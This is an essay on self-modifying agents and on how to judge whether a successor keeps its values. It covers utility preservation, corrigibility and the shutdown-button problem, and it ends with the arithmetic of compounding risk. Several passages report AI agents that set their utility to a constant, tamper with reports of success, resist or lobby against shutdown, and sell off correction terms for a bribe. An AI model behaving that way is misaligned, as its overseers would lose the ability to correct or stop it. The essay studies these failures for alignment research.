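# Self-modification and successor agents: judging whether a change preserves an agent's values

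## What does it mean for a changed agent to keep its values?

Decision theorists and computer scientists call anything an "agent" if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them for some end. A person is an agent, and so is a program that plays chess. Most of an agent's actions change only its surroundings. But the agent is also part of the world, made of neurons or of code running on a chip, and a sufficiently skilled agent can change itself too. Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, memory, hardware or values. The agent that exists after the change is its successor, whether it replaces the original or runs beside it.

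Self-modification is attractive because an agent that thinks faster or remembers more will usually get more of what it wants, and it can use some of the new ability to look for the next improvement. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine able to design a better machine, which would start a chain of such improvements. Somewhere along the chain, the agent may stop wanting what the first agent wanted. Value drift is a change in what an agent pursues that the original did not intend and would not endorse. Fidelity is the degree to which a successor pursues what the original valued, judged by the original's values. An agent that cares about its present aims has to use its present mind to estimate fidelity before it makes a change.

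### Policies and utility functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe such an agent in a few definitions. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In this model every history gets a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds the numbers up over time, with later ones counting for less:

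total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

A chess program's policy determines its move in each position, and its utility function may be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

A policy covers whole histories, so learning from experience does not count as changing it. A player who gives up an opening after losing with it five times may have followed a single rule all along, since the rule can include dropping openings that keep losing. To represent self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts. The first acts on the world, and the second names the policy that will choose the agent's next action or, in a variant of the model, the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that names its current policy or utility function does not modify itself.

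An agent can also change itself by accident. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified its future policy. A change can also alter the agent's goal directly. In one of the paper's examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in the text interface it uses to submit moves, and sends a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. From then on, its score is perfect whatever happens on the board.

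### Rewriting oneself and building another

In the model just described, rewriting one's own code is nearly the same as building a separate agent, because at every step the agent chooses which agent acts next, and its present self is one of the candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of its own environment, finds "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure that one's own goals stay the same. The future self is another part of the environment, which the present self can shape in advance but cannot supervise.

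The same idea appears in mathematical logic. An agent that gives a second agent general permission to act has to trust reasoning it has not checked. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its source code is in the same position, because it wants to be sure that whatever it proves after the change will be true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) model self-modification as an agent approving the construction of other, highly similar agents. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors that share it, so that the pattern repeats. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the conditions under which an agent's properties persist in this way. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav define a "successor alignment problem"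 that an AI must solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to itself.

Rewriting an agent still differs in practice from building a new one. A rewritten agent starts with the values it had and may lose them, while a newly built agent has no values until somebody puts them in. *Embedded Agency* treats this second task, value loading, as a further problem on top of trusting one's future self. Value loading is hard for any agent that cannot write out in detail what it wants, which includes every human. But success is measured the same way in both cases. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats self-improvement as a relation between a base agent and a proposed modification, rather than a property of a single program. Fidelity is also a relation, so nobody can judge whether a successor is faithful without knowing what it is supposed to be faithful to.

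### Three standards of fidelity

A successor might count as faithful because it has the same stored utility function, because it makes the same choices in the same situations, or because the original agent would approve of it if the original understood the result. A small example shows that a successor can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Suppose a program looks after a fish pond. Its utility function is the number of live fish at the end of the year, and it recognises fish with a camera and an image routine. Its policy determines when to feed them and when to run the air pump. The program then installs a faster image routine that mistakenly counts plastic fish as well. The stored utility function is unchanged, but the successor fills the pond with plastic fish. The original would rate this outcome very low, because its own image routine would find hardly any fish in the pond.

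Suppose instead that the program replaces its utility function and planner with a long table that lists the old policy's action for every possible history. The successor makes the same choices, and the fish do as well as before, but it no longer stores a goal. Or suppose that the program keeps its utility function but learns that warm water holds less oxygen. The successor then runs the pump on hot nights, when the original would have left it off. The original would welcome this change once it understood that the fish could suffocate without the pump.

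As the plastic fish example shows, locking a piece of code may not protect an agent's values. A stored function refers to things in the world through the agent's concepts and senses, which lie outside the function. A related failure can occur even when the camera works. An agent often works towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its real objective. *The Self-Improvement Problem* contains a result in which the gap between the two makes the agent's score on the real objective fall, although the agent never modifies its goals.

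The table shows a weakness in judging an agent's values by its choices, which Everitt and colleagues state formally. For any policy π, we can define a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action is the one π picks and 0 otherwise, and π is optimal for that function. The pond table's choices therefore fit two goals equally well, keeping fish alive and agreeing with the table, and no amount of observation will show which is right. The difference matters when somebody adds capacity. A better planner that aims to keep fish alive will find new ways to do so, but one that aims to agree with the table can't improve on the choices the table already makes.

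A more basic objection to the same-choices standard is that a more capable successor must fail it. If the original and the successor are in the same environment and choose the same action after every history, the same histories occur with the same probabilities, so the two have equal expected utility. To do better, the successor has to act differently after some history. This applies even to the changes Everitt and colleagues mention that save computing time while behaviour stays essentially the same. Where time matters, the faster agent acts when the slower one would still be thinking, and that is a different choice. An agent that insists on identical choices can therefore move to equivalent hardware, but it cannot get better at anything.

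The remaining option, approval, comes closest to what fidelity means, since it lets the successor surprise the original as long as the surprises serve what the original cares about. But the original cannot check the successor's decisions one at a time, because if it could predict them all, it would already be about as capable as the successor. It has to reason from general principles about a mind whose specific decisions it cannot predict, which researchers call Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses the route beforehand and trusts her later self with the details.

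The clause "if it understood the result" is also a problem, because explaining the result to the original agent could itself change that agent. *Embedded Agency* asks the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too confused to count as having goals, or may want things that make sense only in a mistaken picture of the world, and well-chosen questions can make it seem to want almost anything. A much more capable successor could be in the same position when it tries to work out what the original wants. The original would have to learn a great deal to understand the result, and enough teaching would change it. Someone who was a devout believer at twenty and is a contented atheist at forty may sincerely say that their younger self would have approved, given what they know now, but the younger self might have called the change corruption. The approval standard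 needs a way to distinguish informing the original from persuading it, and I know of no general rule for doing so.

### The emulated person

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the goals of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser describes an imaginary John Doe who feels that, given enough computing power and time to think, he could change himself many times and keep his goals. Fallenstein, who worked on mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, replies that Doe is probably wrong, and that ordinary life misleads him. She says that people do change their values, but their brains keep the same basic design and the changes stay within a narrow range. People take up environmentalism or drop it, but they don't come to believe that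 every household tool ought to be triangular, as someone with a redesigned brain might.

Later that year Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, expressed the opposite intuition in the comments under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post about how slowly theoretical research advances. MIRI was then studying the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what an agent can prove about the soundness of its own reasoning. Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own future behaviour well enough despite any such limit, and that he had not yet seen why AI systems should be different.

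Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a computer runs a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent to save the world, and it wants to keep its values. It considers billions of changes, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe enough to make.

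The example works with any careful, able person, not just Steinhardt. Suppose a woman now runs as software, can edit her own simulated neurons, and wants to become far more capable without coming to care about different things. A risk too small to notice in one change becomes serious over a billion changes. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. Either she presses on and fails, ending up with very different values or ceasing to function, or she works out how sure she must be of each change, sees that ordinary reasoning cannot make her that sure, and stops long before the billionth. The only way Fallenstein knew for her to succeed was to have formal proofs, checked by machine, for most of the changes.

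This is an expert's expectation about an experiment that nobody has run. Fallenstein presented it that way and said that a convincing case for the emulation's success would shift her view. Steinhardt did not make that case. He denied that the emulation captured their disagreement, and said his real complaint was that MIRI's abstract argument lacked concrete examples. The exchange left open whether a person can rely on ordinary careful reasoning through a long series of changes to herself.

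The simpler standards of fidelity don't help her much. Her values are spread over memories, habits and feelings, so she can't copy them unchanged as she could a utility function stored in one place. She also can't require her future self to make identical choices if she wants to become more capable. She has to ask whether she would approve of the woman she would become, though she may understand that woman only about as well as a toddler understands its parents.

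### When the test itself can change

An agent might monitor itself by writing down, before each change, what it values and how it would recognise those values, then going through the list afterwards. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, gives a reason to distrust such checks once the changes go deep enough. Perrier argues that every modification must leave something unchanged, because otherwise nothing marks the result as an altered version of the same system rather than a new one.

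Perrier puts this into algebra. An operator U turns one state of the system into the next. An operator D represents the distinctions the system makes among its own features, and R represents the description of itself that it builds from those distinctions. If applying U and then D gives the same result as applying D and then U, the distinctions survive the change. If the order matters, then the order of U and R matters too, unless the terms happen to cancel. For a starting state s, the successor's description of itself, RUs, then differs from the old description carried forward through the change, URs.

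In weak self-modification, the system cannot alter some structure that marks its identity. In strong self-modification, it can edit its own tests of identity, so it can no longer rely on them to establish that it is still the same system. According to Perrier, existing software does not reach strong self-modification. Promptbreeder, for instance, rewrites the prompts that generate and evaluate its later prompts, but part of its evaluation machinery stays fixed.

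Much of this follows from how Perrier defines the strong case, and the algebra does not show that such a system's values must drift. Becoming a different system also need not mean losing the original's values, since an agent built from scratch may serve its builder's aims perfectly well. The argument matters here because it affects the evidence that values have been kept. If a change can alter how the emulated woman reads her list, or how strictly she marks herself, then a pass afterwards is weak evidence, because a successor who has drifted may sincerely report that she cares about exactly what she always did. An unaltered copy of her could do the marking instead. The change would not have affected the copy's judgement, but the copy would have to assess someone cleverer than itself.

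## Should an agent always protect its present values?

The emulated woman assumes that she ought to keep her values. The best-known reason for thinking so comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expects almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions, and he calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that an advanced system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He was writing about AI systems, but his reasoning applies to any agent that can change itself.

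### The argument from present goals

An agent that slightly alters its goals will pursue the altered goals in everything it does afterwards, and the result may be very bad by its present goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent has all the skill of the original and uses it to destroy books. So an agent that wants books to survive has a reason to keep that goal, because its future actions will affect whether they do.

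This argument applies only to things an agent wants for their own sake. A book lover who collects stamps to pay for books can give up the stamps without any loss. The argument also gives no reason to avoid changes that leave goals alone. But an agent that found such changes hard to recognise might decline to improve itself at all, as the legal scholar Peter Salib has argued AI systems would.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. If an agent's utility is the length of time its stored function is zero, it does best by setting the function to zero. An agent with scarce storage may delete a part of the function that it never expects to use. Omohundro thinks both cases are unlikely and is more interested in a third, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict can give itself a desire to retaliate against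 anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and then show its rivals the new utility function. If this deters them, the agent achieves its original goals better than it would have without the change.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a consistent set of goals to protect. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever being better off. He expects a self-improving agent to remove such loops, partly because rivals could exploit them. But the traveller must give up one of the three preferences to remove the loop, and the advice to protect one's present values doesn't settle which. The emulated woman probably has many such loops. If she follows Omohundro's other recommendation and works out exactly what her goals are before she edits herself, doing so will already change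 some of what she pursues.

### Three ways of scoring a change

Everitt and colleagues put Omohundro's verbal argument into mathematics and found that it depends on how an agent calculates the value of an action. They define three kinds of agent. In the equations below, h is the history so far, a is an action, which may include a change to the agent, and h′ is the history after the action and the next percept. E[…] is the average over possible percepts, weighted by their probability. Q is the value the agent gives the action, V is the value of everything after the next percept, and γ is the same discount as before.

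Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ V_later(h′) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V_now(h′, old policy) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V_now(h′, new policy) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if no change could affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it would actually do after being changed.

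The pond program illustrates the difference. Suppose it has two days left to run, γ is 0.9, and it gets 0.8 for each day it looks after the fish and 0 for each day it doesn't. Today it can choose between two actions that both feed the fish. "Keep" leaves the program as it is, while "rewrite" also replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A program with that function has no reason to do anything, so suppose it neglects the fish tomorrow.

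| Agent | Value of "keep" | Value of "rewrite" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.80 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because its successor will be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent no policy can beat permanently setting utility to 1, since 1 is the highest score possible at every step. In the worst case, the resulting agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop.

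The ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting its goal and keeping it, because it expects to go on feeding the fish either way. It will rewrite the goal if it happens to break ties in that direction, or if rewriting offers even a trivial advantage. For example, if the rewriting command also dropped a few extra flakes of food into the pond, worth 0.01 today, "rewrite" would score 1.53 against 1.52.

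Only the realistic agent foresees that the fish will be neglected and counts this against the change. To do so, it must both predict its successor's behavior accurately and judge that behavior by its present values. The hedonistic agent would rewrite itself even if it foresaw exactly how its successor would behave. The ignorant agent judges by its present values, but it applies them to a future that won't happen.

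Everitt and colleagues then prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, so is every policy it later adopts, at least in the situations it reaches. If a proposed policy would lead to worse actions than the old one after some percept, the agent won't choose it, because every percept has some chance of occurring and the new policy therefore has a lower expected value. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still adopt changes that do no harm, and nobody has to build in a penalty for self-modification.

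The proof shows less than it may seem to. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same quantity that the agent maximises. They also assume that the agent knows what every change will do to it, so the proof doesn't cover agents that misjudge changes. And an agent that keeps its goal may still tamper with the evidence about whether it is succeeding. For example, a chess program that would never change its utility function might alter the board software to report wins.

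In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed to remedy the tampering by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and he cares about their happiness. Watching a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

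Hibbard also asked whether such an agent might change its utility function and start deceiving itself. He proved that it would not, assuming that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or write its program, and it changes only for a strict improvement. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to make a strictly better choice in some later situation. But the present policy, by definition, makes the best available choice in every situation, including the choice of what to become next, so no switch can be strictly better.

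This proof relies heavily on the rule that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that never changes itself when it sees a tie will keep its goals without understanding why it should. In their own theorem, they drop the rule and show that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties.

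### An agent that sells its goals

Even a realistic agent doesn't always keep its goals. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory in a toy world. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent never has to learn because it predicts its world perfectly and searches every possible course of action.

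In most of the simulations, the agent behaves as the theorem predicts. Before the button press, it is indifferent to a change in its reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5, because it would keep building petrol cars anyway. It refuses to let the reward rise to 2 or more, because its successor might then build the wrong cars. The agent protects the behaviour its reward function produces rather than the exact reward values.

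Holtman then adds an unstoppable weasel and a cat that offers a bribe. The weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, and no goal survives that, however much the agent wants to keep it. The cat will conjure up some new petrol cars if the agent deletes a correction term from its reward function. This term compensates the agent for whatever it loses when people press the button, so that it has no reason to lobby them to wait. The agent refuses two cars and four, but accepts six, and its successor starts lobbying to delay the button. In some runs, the agent foresees the bribe and lobbies beforehand to put its successor in a position where the altered goals will do less damage.

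The agent makes no mistake here. By its present reward function, six extra cars outweigh the loss from having a successor with slightly different goals. The argument for preservation shows only that an agent usually loses something by changing its goals, and an agent will accept a loss if it gets enough in return. A person could reason the same way. Suppose the emulated woman cares about relieving poverty, and a donor offers to give ten million pounds to the poor if she lets him delete that concern. If she would never have raised ten million herself, her concern for the poor is a reason to accept.

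To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function. The agent then turned down an offer of 5,004 cars to change the function but accepted 5,006. In a more complicated world, however, a large penalty may lead the agent to devote many resources to guarding its reward function against remote accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail, because the agent will hand over two cars to someone who threatens to alter its goals, even if the threat is barely credible.

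### Not knowing what to value

In the arguments so far, the agent's present goals are the standard for judging a change, and those goals are taken as given. By this reasoning, the book burner has the same reason to keep burning books as the book lover has to keep saving them. Someone who suspects her goals are mistaken needs a different argument.

Suppose the emulated woman thinks it 60 per cent likely that insects don't matter morally. If she locked in that view today, she would have a 60 per cent chance of caring about the right things. If a year of study would raise that chance to 90 per cent, she should leave the question open. In a sense she would still be protecting her aim of caring about whatever deserves it, and only her opinion about insects may change.

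How designers build this openness into an agent matters a great deal. If the agent has a fixed aim but is uncertain how to fulfil it, it can judge new evidence useful by its present values. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead replaces one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It foresees that its successor will pursue a different goal, and it judges that outcome by its current utility function.

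Uncertainty also does not help when the agent is asking the wrong question. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine a system whose programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The programmers believe that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The system would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

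The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), raises a problem that more study may not solve. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't learn any other way, and some also change what she cares about. Having a first child often does both. Paul's opening example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who accepted all say that they love their new lives and that you can't understand until you try. You don't know what it would be like, so you can't put a value on it, and your friends' enthusiasm may be only an effect of becoming vampires.

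A new sense or a new emotion could put the emulated woman in the same position. The realistic agent's formula uses the number her present utility function gives each outcome, and she may not have a number for this one. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replies to Paul that a person can treat the missing value like any other unknown. She can use other people's reports to estimate how likely she is to value the new life at each level, then take the average weighted by those probabilities. Paul thinks this leaves something out, because the woman would be basing an intimate choice on statistics about strangers. Paul suggests that people instead decide whether they want to discover what the experience is like and who they will become.

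Pettigrew's reply works well enough for values about the world, such as the survival of books, because the woman can estimate what her successor would do for books without knowing how it would feel to be that successor. It is less helpful for values about the experience itself. She would learn how much her successor is likely to enjoy her life, which is the hedonistic agent's question, but she would still have to decide how much that enjoyment should count now.

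In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that a person whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Leaving past selves aside, suppose that a change would make the emulated woman care less about her friends and more about mathematics. She now rates the changed life 3 out of 10 and her current life 6. Her successor would rate the changed life 9, while if she doesn't change, she will still rate her current life 6. If the later self has weight w, the changed life is worth 3(1 − w) + 9w, or 3 + 6w, and staying is worth 6, so she should change if w is more than one half.

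Pettigrew's view fits how many people think about their own lives. Someone saving for old age may give weight to tastes that she doesn't yet have. But the view partly shares the hedonistic agent's problem, because it can favor rewriting. The pond program values "rewrite" at 0.80 by its present utility function, while a successor whose utility is always 1 would value it at 1.90. A weighted average of the two exceeds 1.52, the value of keeping, once the successor's weight is above about 0.65. Pettigrew can resist this by giving less weight to selves that have little in common with the present one. The selves also need a common scale, because doubling all the numbers in a utility function doubles the agent's influence on the average without changing its preferences. A successor shouldn't get her way just because she feels everything more intensely.

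### Leaving room for correction

An agent whose values may be wrong could let somebody else correct them. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also ensures that any successor it builds is corrigible in the same ways. The case for corrigibility is that programmers are unlikely to specify complicated goals correctly on the first attempt. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than a full specification of human values, since people can ask a system to remain open to correction before they agree on all the values it should have.

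Corrigibility conflicts directly with the argument for preservation. Suppose an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. Correction would be a loss as measured by U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent it, even though it understands what they intended. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove this incentive. According to Soares and colleagues, the penalty only encourages the agent to look for ways to mislead people that fall outside its definition of deception. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody should fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

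"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the problem of getting an agent to accept correction, in which the only correction is a button that shuts the agent down. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, says the agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, avoid trying to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal utility function until the press and a fixed reward for shutting down afterwards. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to keep people away from the button, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

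A more careful approach adjusts the reward so that the agent is indifferent. Let N be the agent's normal utility and S the utility that rewards a proper shutdown. After a press, the agent receives

S + (expected N without a press) − (expected S after a press).

On average, the last two terms make a press worth exactly as much to the agent as no press, so the agent will not give up anything to influence whether a press happens. The agent also shuts down properly after a press, because the correction is fixed by then and only S is left to maximise.

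The indifference extends to successors. Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. It won't do this if it takes even a moment's computing time. Unstoppable machines would score very badly on S after a press, but the correction term makes up for the loss. The same holds when the agent rewrites its own code, so it may lose the shutdown behaviour the first time keeping it is slightly inconvenient.

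The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to some odd plans. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and since the agent considers only the cases without a press, it now expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, as if arranging to be shut down after tails would prevent the coin from landing tails.

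Holtman replies that part of the trouble with successors comes from the mathematical model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Once he puts the function inside the world, the agent has a reason to preserve all of it, including the part about shutting down. Without a correction term, the car-factory agent diverts some of its production into lobbying people to delay pressing the button. With Holtman's version of the term, it doesn't lobby, and it builds petrol cars until the button is pressed and electric cars afterwards. He proves that the design meets all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in a large class of worlds. The cat's bribe lies outside that class. Holtman also mentions his later analysis of an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like.

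The emulated woman has her own reasons to want correction. She fears that a bad edit could change her values without her noticing, and friends who can restore an earlier version could protect her from that. She has to value this power, because if she were indifferent to it, she wouldn't spend ten minutes making sure that it still works on her next version. Valuing it requires her to believe that she may be wrong in ways she can't see. Soares and colleagues would like to build an agent that understands this about itself, and say that nobody is close to describing one formally. A drawback of correction is that her friends could also undo a change of mind that was an improvement.

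### Telling growth from drift

If some changes of value are improvements, the woman needs a way to recognise them without approving of everything her successor happens to like. She could judge a change by how it came about. Before she starts, she writes down the processes she trusts to alter what she cares about, whatever they lead her to conclude. Her list might include studying evidence and arguing with people who disagree with her. A later change in her values counts as endorsed growth if one of these processes produced it and would have produced a different result had the facts been different. A change is drift if it came about in another way and she didn't knowingly accept it for the sake of something else.

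Suppose she studies the nervous systems of insects, finds good evidence that they feel pain, and begins to care about them. This is growth, because she would not have begun to care if the evidence had pointed the other way. Now suppose instead that she enlarges her memory, and the edit accidentally weakens an emotional response, so that she no longer minds cruelty. Her successor may later find clever arguments for not minding it, and may sincerely believe them, but this is still drift because the arguments did not cause the change.

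The same test helps separate information from persuasion. A persuader who could have talked her into either side of a question hasn't taught her anything about it, even if every sentence was true. To apply the test, she has to know whether the opposite case would also have convinced her, which people seldom do. If she were an emulation, she could at least ask the persuader to argue the other side to a copy of her.

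The test gives the wrong answer about parenthood. Parents mostly come to love whatever child they have, so the process doesn't depend much on the facts about the child, and the test counts a widely welcomed change as drift. If the woman dropped the requirement that the process respond to facts, parenthood would pass, but so would a drug that made her content with anything, if she had put it on the list.

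The agent's list of trusted influences may itself be wrong. Someone who grew up in a sect might trust only the leader's sermons, and the test would then count every doubt she picked up elsewhere as drift. A test of whether her values have been preserved can't correct values that were bad to begin with. Outsiders might be able to correct them, if she has left them the power to do so.

A long series of changes causes more trouble. When the woman learns that a process on her list is unreliable, she ought to be able to remove it. But if each version of her may revise the list for the next, every version can approve of its immediate successor while the first would be horrified by the last. She could keep a copy of her original self and stop whenever she can no longer explain to it why the list has changed. This would limit how far she could drift, but it would also limit her growth, because the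 copy may be unable to understand a good change.

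## How sure must the agent be about each change?

Fallenstein expected the emulated woman to fail because small risks build up over a long series of changes. A short calculation shows how fast. Let p be the chance that a change she accepts will spoil her values. She keeps them through the first change with probability 1 − p. If the second change carries the same risk, and its success has nothing to do with how the first turned out, she keeps them through both with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that all of n changes preserve her values is therefore

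(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1 per cent risk in each change, she has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping her values through 100 changes and about a 0.004 per cent chance, or 1 in 23,000, of keeping them through 1,000. When p is small, the formula is close to e^(−pn), so the overall risk depends on p multiplied by n. If she wants to make ten times as many changes at the same overall risk, each one must carry a tenth of the risk.

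| Number of changes | Chance that all succeed if p is 1% | Chance that all succeed if p is 1 in 10,000 | Largest p that leaves a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million | almost none | almost none | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion | almost none | almost none | 1 in 9.5 billion |

To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the billion changes in Fallenstein's example, the agent can make only roughly one mistake in 10 billion judgements. Someone who made one judgement a minute, day and night, would need about 19,000 years to make that many. Bundling a thousand edits into one large change doesn't help, because the bundle is safe only if every edit in it is safe and the edits don't interfere with each other.

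In the formula, p is the risk that a change she accepts is harmful, which can be very different from the error rate of her review. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed edits are harmful, and that her review passes all the good ones and 1 per cent of the harmful ones. She accepts 80 good edits for every 0.2 harmful ones, so p is about 1 in 400. If 99 of every 100 proposals are harmful, the same review passes one good edit for every 0.99 harmful ones, and p is about one half. An agent that searches widely for clever edits may well be in this second position. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that the scores used to accept updates can rise while externally measured correctness falls.

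She can lower p by turning down edits she is unsure about. The Arbital article *Reliable prediction* says the usual statistical guarantees are too weak when new cases may not resemble old ones and one mistake can be catastrophic. It recommends predictors that indicate when they may be unreliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits are harmful, and she turns down 200 as doubtful, including 9 of the harmful ones. The risk in the remaining edits is 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 100. But this works only if harmful edits tend to look doubtful.

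### Unequal risks and shared mistakes

The risk can differ from one change to the next. The chance that the agent keeps her values through every change is the product of the chances for each change, and when the risks are small, it depends on their sum. An endless series of changes can therefore be fairly safe if the risks shrink quickly enough. If the first change carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to 2 per cent, and the agent has about a 98 per cent chance of keeping her values for ever.

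Fallenstein acknowledged that the emulation's reasoning would eventually become better than a human's, which might make the later changes safer. But each version also has to judge a more complicated successor, so the emulation's judgement has to improve faster than the task gets harder. The emulation must also make the earliest changes with the reasoning it starts with.

Mistakes may also have a common cause. Suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that her way of judging edits is sound, so that none will go wrong, or flawed, so that each has a 2 per cent risk. The first edit still has a 1 per cent risk, but her chance of getting through 100 edits without a mistake is now about 57 per cent instead of 37, and her chance of getting through 1,000 is about 50 per cent instead of almost nothing. The average number of mistakes is the same, but they all occur in the cases where her method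 is flawed, and one mistake would have been enough to ruin those anyway.

This makes Fallenstein's target less hopeless than it looks, because one reason for confidence can cover all billion edits. The woman could be 95 per cent sure of a general principle which, if true, limits the risk in each edit to 1 in 20 billion. Her chance of getting through a billion edits would then be about 90 per cent. Machine-checked proofs would give her this kind of confidence, since most of her remaining doubts would be about the logic and the checking program, which are the same for every edit.

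Common causes of error make review less reliable when they affect the people checking the edits. If two reviewers each miss 1 per cent of harmful edits, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If they have the same blind spots and so miss the same edits, 1 in 100 gets past both. A copy of the woman is a convenient second reviewer, but it probably has nearly all of her blind spots.

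### Catching and undoing mistakes

So far we have assumed that a single mistake is permanent. If the woman finds and reverses a share d of her bad changes before they do any harm, the effective risk falls from p to p(1 − d). To get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, she would have to miss only 1 bad change in 100 million. Four independent checks that each miss 1 per cent would be enough. But if all four checks miss the same 1 bad change in 1,000, the effective risk can't fall below about 1 in 100,000, however many similar checks she adds.

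Late repairs help too. Suppose a faithful version has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and a version that has gone wrong has a 10 per cent chance of being restored at each step. In the long run, losses and recoveries balance:

0.01 × (chance of being faithful) = 0.10 × (chance of having drifted).

The chance of being faithful therefore settles at 0.10/0.11, or about 91 per cent, however many changes she makes. Without repair, it would fall to 0.004 per cent after 1,000 changes. But the improvement lasts only while repair remains possible, and a successor whose values have changed has the same reason to protect her new values as the original had to protect the old ones. Someone else may have to make the repair, perhaps before she does anything irreversible.

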